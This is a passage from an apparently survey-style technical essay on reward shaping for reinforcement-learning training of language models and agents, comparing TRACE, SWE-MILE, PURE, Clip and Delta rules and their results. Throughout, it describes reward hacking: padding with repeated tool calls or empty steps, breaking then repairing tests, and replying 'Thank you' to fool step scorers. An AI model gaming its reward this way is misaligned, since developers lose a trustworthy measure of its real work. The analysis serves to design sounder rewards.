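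GRPO keeps no such estimates. Assigning rewards turn by turn doesn't restore a preference either, because shaping changes the full return from a given turn onwards by minus the potential at that turn, and nothing the agent does from then on affects that amount. But it can add noise. Suppose three attempts begin with call A, a fourth wastes its first call, and none receives a final-answer reward. From turn 2 onwards, the first three have an undiscounted return of −0.8 and the fourth has 0, so the fourth attempt's second action gets an advantage of +1.73, whatever that action is. This noise averages out over many attempts, but it hardly helps the agent learn.

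If training keeps the final potential, the extra rewards separate the attempts. In the earlier GRPO group, they produce the same totals and advantages as one-to-one matching without a penalty. But the agent then earns reward for resembling the reference. An attempt that uses different companies' tools, scores 0 against both targets and gets the right answer earns 1. That is less than the 1.55 earned by an attempt that makes calls A and B with their wrong dates and gives a wrong answer.

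A designer has to choose between a bonus that distinguishes failed attempts and one that can't change the best policy, because the first requires the total bonus over an attempt to depend on what the agent did, and the second requires that it doesn't. Most recent systems keep the potential and rely on a small weight to limit its effect.

Weighting a potential by a constant preserves the guarantee, because the result is still a potential. Clipping individual rewards breaks the guarantee, because a large loss may no longer cancel the gains around it. Subtracting a group average from each turn's reward also breaks it, because the total then depends on the number of turns. For example, if the average were −0.1, a copy that left the potential unchanged would receive +0.1.

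### Searches that make the answer likelier

For search agents, the potential can be the likelihood of the correct answer. Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, use a second language model, the teacher, to measure how likely the correct answer is given the transcript so far. Each turn, made up of some reasoning and a tool call, earns the increase:

log p(answer | transcript after the turn) − log p(answer | transcript before it)

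The work appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. On seven question-answering benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way scored on average 11.8% higher in exact match and 13.6% higher in F1 than the same model trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that uses a learned value estimate.

Xie and colleagues describe the guidance as policy-invariant, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee this. Its sum over an attempt is the final log-likelihood minus the first, so policy invariance also requires subtracting the final log-likelihood at the end state. If training doesn't subtract it, agents gain by producing transcripts from which the teacher can predict the answer, even if their own answer is wrong. Multiplying the guidance by a constant weight wouldn't change this. Clipping or normalising single turns would stop the intermediate log-likelihoods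 from cancelling, whether or not the final one is subtracted.

A repeated search brings no new information, but a language model's predictions can shift when the same passage appears twice in its context. The potential may therefore change after a repeated search, whereas the best-score potential stays the same. Gains in answer accuracy also don't show whether the model repeats searches, because neither exact match nor F1 counts them.

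*TRACE*, from July 2026, uses a similar potential but measures the share of the remaining gap that each call closes. Let ℓ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens under a model with fixed weights. It is 0 if the model is certain of the answer and negative otherwise. The gap is d = −ℓ + 0.1, and a call earns

log(d before the call / d after the call)

Shrinking the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 earns a credit of 0.69, while shrinking it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02, although both steps reduce the gap by 0.1. Over a whole attempt, these credits add up to log(first gap / last gap), so redundant calls in the middle can't increase the total.

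For the reward used in training, *TRACE* averages each call's credit with that of the next two calls, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64, because a search may only turn up a link, with the evidence appearing when the agent opens the page a turn later. This passes credit back to useful searches, but also to useless ones. If a decisive call comes well before the end of the attempt and the calls around it achieve nothing, it keeps 41% of its credit (1/2.44), and the call just before it receives 33% (0.8/2.44), even if that call only repeated an earlier one.

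The last few calls also receive a share of the attempt's GRPO advantage. In one of the paper's examples, the agent must name the venue of a boxing match. It opens a report that names the venue, then searches the text for confirmation. The confirming search gets +0.00 under the simple formula, which the researchers present as a sign that repeated confirmation isn't rewarded. Under their training settings, however, the last tool call of an attempt also gets 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 times the attempt's advantage. With an advantage of +1 and a turn-credit weight of 0.2, the redundant search ends up with 1 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 1.32, more than the 1 it would get under plain GRPO.

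The theorem's guarantee fails in *TRACE*, even though training doesn't clip the turn credits or normalise them across the group. It fails because training keeps the final value, spreads credit over several turns and adds a share of the outcome. *TRACE* acknowledges that the last two prevent exact cancellation, and accepts this in order to credit early searches.

*TRACE* trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on synthetic questions that require evidence from at least two documents, allowing up to 60 tool calls per attempt. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard searches in a fixed collection of documents, the smaller model scored 7.2 before training, 30.0 with GRPO and 35.6 with *TRACE*. The larger model scored 8.4, 36.4 and 42.6. Averaged over four benchmarks, the smaller model scored 29.5 with GRPO and 34.0 with *TRACE*, and the larger scored 32.5 and 38.1.

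A comparison of formulas suggests that cancellation had little to do with these gains. With the plain change in log-probability, which cancels exactly, the smaller model scored 32.4. Dividing that change by the remaining gap breaks the cancellation, but the score rose to 34.6. The logarithmic version, which cancels again, scored 35.5. The scale of the credits seems to have mattered more. Each score comes from a single training run, so the 0.9-point difference between the last two may be chance.

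*TRACE* argues that its method resists repetition but does not measure this. The training software logged repeated queries and reopened documents, but the paper compares methods by accuracy and length of attempts. Early in training, attempts lengthened faster with *TRACE* than with GRPO. The researchers regard this as a healthy sign of exploration, which is plausible given the better scores, but a count of repeated queries would have settled whether the longer attempts reflected exploration or repetition.

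### Progress on files and tests

Software tasks offer potentials that don't depend on a language model's estimate. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) trains agents to repair bugs in existing code or write a whole repository from a specification. For repairs, it combines two potentials.

The first tracks navigation. Each file relevant to the repair scores 0 at the start, 0.2 once its path appears in the agent's search results and 1 once the agent has seen its contents. The potential is the average of the files' best scores so far, so rereading a file doesn't raise it. This is the potential from the trip example, with files as the targets.

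The second potential tracks verification. It is the share of the originally failing tests that now pass, minus a penalty if the agent has broken any tests that used to pass. The penalty is 0.1 plus half the share of those previously passing tests that are now broken. The potential uses the current state of the tests instead of the best so far. If an agent breaks 10 of 100 working tests, it loses 0.15, and repairing them only returns the 0.15. The system measures these changes by replaying the agent's edits in a second copy of the repository while the agent keeps working, which adds about two seconds to an attempt.

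Navigation has a weight of 0.05 and verification a weight of 0.2. A step's credit is the change in the weighted sum at that step, plus 0.2 times the later changes, discounted by 0.9 per step, minus a penalty for any badly formatted tool calls. Training adds this credit to an advantage based on the final test result.

The credit for later changes has a side effect like the one in *TRACE*. Suppose the agent rereads a file and then makes an edit that fixes every test. The second reading leaves the potential unchanged but earns 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036 because it comes just before the edit. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold even for repairs, where Cui and colleagues don't clip the rewards. Training also keeps the final potential. Keeping that potential is less of a concern for tests than for similarity scores, since the designers want the agent to pass the tests. The navigation part, however,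 rewards opening the files that the reference points to.

For whole repositories, the potential is the number of passing tests. The shaping reward for each step is the change in that number, clipped to between −6 and +3 and multiplied by 0.1. An agent could therefore gain reward by breaking tests and then repairing them. Breaking 12 tests in one edit would lose 0.6, and repairing them three at a time over four edits would gain 1.2. The training software merges consecutive edits to the same files into one check, which would block the simplest version of this exploit but not one that alternates between files.

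An agent is still unlikely to learn to break tests and then repair them for reward, because each step is credited mostly with its own reward. The edit that breaks the tests gets −0.6 plus a share of the reward for later repairs. Even for an endless series of repairs, that share is at most 0.2 × 0.3 × 9 = 0.54, so the breaking edit's total credit is always negative. Clipping is more likely to affect honest work. An agent that makes 12 tests pass with one edit earns 0.3, while one that takes four edits earns 1.2.

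The table shows results for repairs with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, as the percentage of tasks solved on two benchmarks and the average number of turns. G-RA, an earlier method that Cui and colleagues reimplemented, gives extra rewards for well-formed tool calls and for using preferred tools, but only when the final reward reaches a threshold.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Turns | SWE-bench Pro | Turns |
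|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 58.2 | 113.5 | 33.9 | 111.6 |
| G-RA | 57.9 | 107.4 | 34.1 | 114.1 |
| *SWE-MILE* without either potential | 59.4 | 115.5 | 34.7 | 115.6 |
| *SWE-MILE* without navigation | 62.0 | 87.3 | 38.0 | 87.8 |
| *SWE-MILE* without verification | 60.7 | 96.4 | 35.8 | 95.7 |
| *SWE-MILE* | 63.8 | 81.8 | 39.3 | 78.4 |

Adding the two potentials raised the success rate by more than four points on both benchmarks and shortened the average attempt by about 34 to 37 turns. For whole repositories, with a 35-billion-parameter model, the scores on two benchmarks were 54.7 and 33.1, compared with 51.3 and 28.0 for GRPO. The attempts were again shorter (72.6 turns against 92.7, and 90.2 against 124.3). The attempt lengths show no sign that clipping taught the agents to split their work into small edits.

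Of the three systems, *SWE-MILE* provides the closest evidence about repetition, but it is indirect. Cui and colleagues argue that their potentials discourage agents from rereading files or from breaking and repairing code, but they report total turns without counting either behaviour. A separate rule also favoured short attempts. If a repair attempt passed the tests but reached the turn or context limit, it received a smaller reward the earlier the tests had first passed. The version without potentials gave such attempts a fixed reward of 0.6. The published scores come from the best checkpoint, chosen from those tested every five training steps, and the paper doesn't report the spread between repeated runs.

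### Extras only for correct answers

G-RA is a correctness gate, which gives extra rewards only if the attempt succeeds. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends such a gate for search agents, after an ungated reward with five components led to reward hacking. In the trip example, a gate means that nine flight searches without a correct answer earn 0 instead of 7.2.

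Inside a correct attempt, the gate does nothing about copies. With raw similarity scores and a final-answer reward of 1, GRPO would reinforce padding even in a group where most attempts succeed:

| Attempt | Answer | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Correct | 2.55 | −0.08 |
| A and B | Correct | 2.55 | −0.08 |
| A five times and B | Correct | 5.75 | +1.49 |
| A only | Wrong | 0 | −1.33 |

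Training makes the two honest attempts slightly less likely, even though they solved the task. A gate also removes the extra rewards from groups in which every attempt fails. This may be one reason G-RA scored about the same as GRPO, although G-RA's extra rewards depended on the form of tool calls rather than progress on the repair.

Replacing the raw scores behind the gate with the final best-score potential gives all three correct attempts a reward of 2.55, so copies no longer increase the reward. One bias remains, because a correct attempt that used other companies' tools would receive only 1, and GRPO would steer the agent away from it.

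## What goes wrong when step scores for one answer are added up?

A language model solving a mathematics problem can receive credit many times for one correct answer, even though it has no reference tool calls to imitate. The process reward models that score its steps often estimate whether the solution so far can still reach that answer. Suppose a solution's three useful steps score 0.8 each. If training adds up the scores, its reward is 2.4. Five more steps that only restate earlier ones leave the answer just as reachable, so they can also score 0.8 each, raising the total to 6.4.

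Even a fourth step that scores 0.1 because it contains a mistake would raise the total from 2.4 to 2.5. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also points out that a few high-scoring steps can make up for wrong ones.

### Empty steps in a mathematics model

Gao, Xu and colleagues reported padding of this kind during training in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (October 2024). They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics questions with known answers, and combined a reward for a correct answer with a score for every step. To label steps for the scoring model, they had another model continue each partial solution eight times and counted a step as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. An empty step after sound reasoning easily passes this test, so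 a high score for it isn't necessarily a scoring error.

During training, solutions became much longer and had many more steps. In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. It wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored 0.98 and 0.93 although they contained no mathematics. Later steps shrank to a single word or an emoji. The last few scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but they still increased the total return, which reached 146.42.

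A correct answer was worth 5 in the main training settings. At that value, a correct solution with three useful steps would earn 7.4, while a wrong one with ten empty steps scored 0.8 each would earn 8.

Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the problems in the MATH benchmark. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%, but adding the step scores lowered it to 11.2% after one pass through the data. With a scoring model that rated each solution only once, at the end, accuracy stayed at 30.6%. That single score added no useful information, but it also did not reward extra steps.

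Gao and colleagues also padded a correct solution by hand with nonsense steps, copies of a middle step, or copies of the last sentence. Summing the step scores strongly favoured padding with nonsense or copies of a middle step, even with a deduction for every step. Averaging the scores favoured padding with copies of the last sentence, once there were enough of them.

### A cap and a difference

Gao and colleagues proposed two rules that limit the total. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each step's score s and replaces any positive result with zero:

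rₖ = min(sₖ − η, 0)

With η = 0.8, every step in the example earns 0, so the solution earns 0 with or without the empty steps. A mistake that scores 0.1 earns −0.7. If the threshold were 0.9, each step would earn −0.1, so the padded solution would earn −0.8 and the original −0.3. A high threshold discourages padding, but it also penalizes solutions that need many steps.

Summing is much less dangerous when no step can earn a positive reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one such reward, the logarithm of the estimated probability that a step is correct. If the scores in the example are such probabilities, the three useful steps earn a total of −0.67 and the padded solution earns −1.79.

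The second rule, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one. In a solution with K steps,

rₖ = sₖ − sₖ₊₁ for every step before the second-to-last

The second-to-last step's reward is its own score, and the last step's reward is zero because the reward for a correct answer already covers that step. In the example, the three rewards are 0, 0.8 and 0. With the five empty steps, they are six zeros, then 0.8 and 0. Both totals are 0.8 because the differences cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and leave only the first step's score.

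Delta can still favour an empty step locally. Suppose the model has written two useful steps and could now write the last one. If the answer is right and worth 5, the return from that point is 5. If the model first inserts an empty step that scores 0.8, the return is 5.8. The solution's total reward is no higher, because the empty step reduces the previous step's reward by 0.8. But training credits a step only with rewards from that step onwards, so this reduction doesn't count against the empty step. Gao and colleagues report accuracy for Delta but not the number of steps, so it is unclear whether this affected their models.

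The table shows accuracy on MATH for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the first column of results, the model always picks its most likely next token, and in the second it samples at random from its predictions.

| Reward used in training | Most likely tokens | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Plus summed step scores, pass 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
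| Plus standardised step scores, pass 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Plus standardised step scores, pass 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Plus Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Plus Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Plus Clip, then Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Both rules prevented the collapse, while standardising the scores only delayed it. The improvement over training on correct answers alone was small. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using Clip and Delta together changed accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.86 points when the models always chose the most likely token, and by +0.41 to +1.84 points with random sampling. Gao and colleagues don't report the spread between repeated runs. The rules clearly made the step scores safer to use, but the evidence that the scores then improved accuracy is weaker.

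### Crediting the weakest step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) describe PURE, a system that uses the minimum of the step scores instead of their sum. They trained its scoring model on steps that people had labelled as right or wrong, and it can give wrong steps negative scores. One of their examples shows how summing can teach a model to plan a solution without carrying it out. The model's answer had three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, several of which were wrong. With summed scores and no baseline, the planning steps had advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while every calculation step had a negative advantage. Even a calculation step that scored 0.90 had an advantage of −0.17, because of the errors after it.

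Training on such advantages makes the model more likely to plan and less likely to calculate. In another of the paper's examples, the model had to add three trigonometric terms. It described seven steps, from rewriting the terms to computing the final value, but never calculated anything.

Under PURE, the return from step t is the lowest score from that step onwards:

Gₜ = min(sₜ, …, sₙ)

This applies through the lowest-scoring step of the whole solution, and later steps get 0. The three useful steps in the example get 0.8 in total, and the total stays at 0.8 if five empty steps scoring 0.8 each are added. If one step scores 0.1, the whole solution gets 0.1, no matter how many good steps it contains.

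In practice, PURE approximates the minimum by multiplying each score by a weight

exp(−sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−sⱼ / T)

which gives low scores the most influence. With the training setting of T = 0.1, a solution with three steps at 0.8 and one at 0.2 earns 0.204. Five more steps at 0.8 raise this to 0.212, so a slight incentive to pad remains. In the example with nine steps, the weighted version (with T = 1) made every step less likely, above all the first wrong one.

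| Solution | Sum | Clip, η = 0.8 | Delta | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three useful steps at 0.8 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Those three, then five empty steps at 0.8 | 6.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Those three, then five empty steps at 0.2 | 3.4 | −3.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| One useful step at 0.8, then two wrong ones at 0.1 | 1.0 | −1.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| One useful step at 0.8, then nothing | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

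Clip, Delta and the minimum all limit the total reward a solution can get, however many steps it has. Clip subtracts reward for each bad step, while the minimum counts only the worst one. Delta's total depends only on the first step, and a later mistake affects only the returns from that step onwards. A version of GRPO that compares whole attempts by their total reward would therefore learn almost nothing from Delta.

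None of these rules gives a model much incentive to finish. Clip and the minimum give the same reward for one good step as for three, and Delta gives the same reward for two as for three. The incentive to finish has to come from the reward for a correct answer.

### How training with the minimum turned out

Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 problems. The table gives the average accuracy of each run's best checkpoint over five mathematics benchmarks. In the last row, only a tenth of the problems had a reward for a correct answer.

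| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Correct answers only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step scores only, minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Step scores and some correct answers | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, with or without the reward for correct answers. By step 80, its average had fallen to about 30, well below the untrained model's. The comparison used the same scoring model throughout, so it is good evidence that summing caused the early collapse. When the minimum was used instead of the sum, models trained with step scores reached a given accuracy in about 30% of the training steps needed when only correct answers were rewarded.

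The highest average, 53.3, is largely due to AMC23, where that model scored 82.5, against 60.0 for the one trained on correct answers only. Without AMC23, their averages are 46.0 and 45.3. The other two models gain more than three points from the combined reward even without it.

Using the lowest step score instead of the sum delayed reward hacking but didn't end it. When Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone, the step rewards rose sharply at step 270 while the share of correct answers fell. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to give an empty reply. They explain that the scoring model reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect the lack of a solution after it. Using the minimum also encourages such short replies, because a further step can lower the reward but can hardly raise it.

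Adding the reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in this mix, training of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at training step 365. Long, repetitive solutions with correct answers had begun to appear four training steps earlier. Repetition can't raise the exact minimum of the step scores, but it doesn't lower it either if the copies score no lower than the weakest step.

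The researchers tried giving such solutions 0 instead of 1 for the correct answer, using a program that looks for repeated text. The model then learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the program couldn't detect. The flight searches with different wrong dates showed the same weakness in filtering out copies.

### Fewer steps, or steps of a different size

A model can also change its reward by changing where its steps begin and end. PURE separates steps at blank lines. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted a baseline, the average step score of the other attempts, once for every step, so solutions with more steps lost more. The model stopped writing blank lines, which made its whole solution a single step. Spreading the baseline over tokens instead of steps solved the problem.

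*ScalePRM* (2025) found that models could learn to write either more steps or fewer. When the reward gave 40% of the weight to the average step score and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution, the number of steps rose steadily along with the reward. Another rule in the paper, which divided the step rewards by the number of steps, led the model to write single-step solutions. As in the trip example, a plain average can reward both padding and omission.

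### Paying for measured improvement

Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, avoid a scoring model altogether. They cut a model's reasoning at words such as "however" and "wait", have the model answer the question several times from each cut, and measure how often it is right. Each step then earns the change in accuracy it brings:

dᵢ = Aᵢ − Aᵢ₋₁

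This runs in the opposite direction to Delta. If accuracy rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the step that caused the rise gets +0.4, whereas Delta would subtract 0.4 from the step before it. In the example with equal scores, a useful step and an empty one both get 0, because neither changes the model's chance of success.

Most changes are close to zero, which leaves little to learn from, so Yue and colleagues look ahead from each step with almost no change to the next clear change within a fixed window and give the step a discounted copy of it. Suppose accuracy stays at 0.2 for three steps and the next step raises it to 0.8. With a discount of 0.9, the successful step gets 0.6 and the three before it get 0.54, 0.49 and 0.44. The total is 2.06 instead of 0.6. The rule again credits several steps for one improvement, and the model could gain by stalling before a step that raises accuracy.

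The trained models wrote shorter answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average output on the AIME24 competition problems fell from 12,605 tokens to 7,065, while its accuracy rose from 28.8% to 29.2%. Without the look-ahead, the outputs averaged 8,638 tokens. A judging model found unhelpful steps in 126 of 500 solutions after training, down from 312. The discount may have limited stalling, and empty steps before a fall in accuracy lose reward in the same way. The rule's main drawback is the computation needed to produce extra answers at every cut.

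Negative rewards are an important part of such rules. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a version that rewarded an agent's progress but didn't penalize its setbacks. From the first half of training to the second, the number of rewarded events per attempt rose from 8.6 to 17.3, while the success rate fell from 17% to 14%. With only the penalties, the success rate was near 3%.

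Another option, closer to one-to-one matching, is to credit a fixed list of milestones. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) lists five milestones for a single competition problem, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. A judging model marks each milestone as reached or not, so reaching it again adds no reward. The rising values encourage the model to go beyond the easy early steps. With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model solved the problem in 92.2% of samples, compared with 10.2% when only the correct answer was rewarded.

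Clay and colleagues also subtract 0.3 if the model reasons in circles without reaching the answer, because models often repeat early steps that earn partial credit. They didn't test the reward without this penalty. A designer would also have to write new milestones for every problem.

### Errors that no formula corrects

These formulas limit how much a model can gain from a flawed score, but they still rely on the scoring model to tell good steps from bad ones. If that model scores a confident but nonsensical step at 0.9, Clip treats the step as faultless, Delta makes it more likely than a valid step that scores 0.7, and taking the minimum doesn't penalize it. Yue and colleagues avoid this error because they measure accuracy directly.

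The opposite error, a low score for a valid step, does the most harm under the minimum, because a single one gives a correct solution a low score. If the scoring model makes this error on 5% of valid steps, and the errors are independent, about 14% of correct solutions with three steps and 40% of those with ten get a low score. The minimum also can't reward recovery, so a model that notices and corrects a mistake still keeps the low score for it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) makes a similar assumption by defining correctness so that every step after an error also counts as wrong.

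Such mistakes are common. Cheng and colleagues' scoring model had an average F1 of 57.5 out of 100 on a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, slightly better than the best published model they compared it with. On PRMBench, it scored 70.2 for soundness but only 52.2 for simplicity, the category that covers redundant steps and circular reasoning, so its scores can't do much to discourage redundancy.

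Scoring models also become less reliable on text unlike their training data, and reinforcement learning keeps changing the text they score. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites a finding that trained step scorers do worse on unfamiliar material than general language models with a suitable prompt.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) tested PURE's minimum with two other scoring models, one supervised and one unsupervised. The supervised one led to reward hacking so quickly in two set-ups that the researchers couldn't evaluate the results. The unsupervised one also failed before training ended with Qwen2.5-7B, which exploited it in a different way.

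One response is to use step scores only early in training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with a fixed weight on its step scores. After update 30, the step rewards kept rising while the outcome reward fell, because the agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a result. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone, so the step scores had changed the agent's behavior more than its final performance.

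The formula in *Cliff* (2026) can give a wrong solution a share λ of a correct solution's credit for the part before the first mistake. If λ is below about 0.3, a correct solution always ranks above a wrong one. But λ has to be close to zero for the formula alone, without relying on the scores, to stop a wrong solution from gaining by making its valid part longer. The main experiments set λ to exactly zero, which also removes the extra credit for real progress before a mistake. Any larger share relies on the judging model to distinguish real reasoning from padding.
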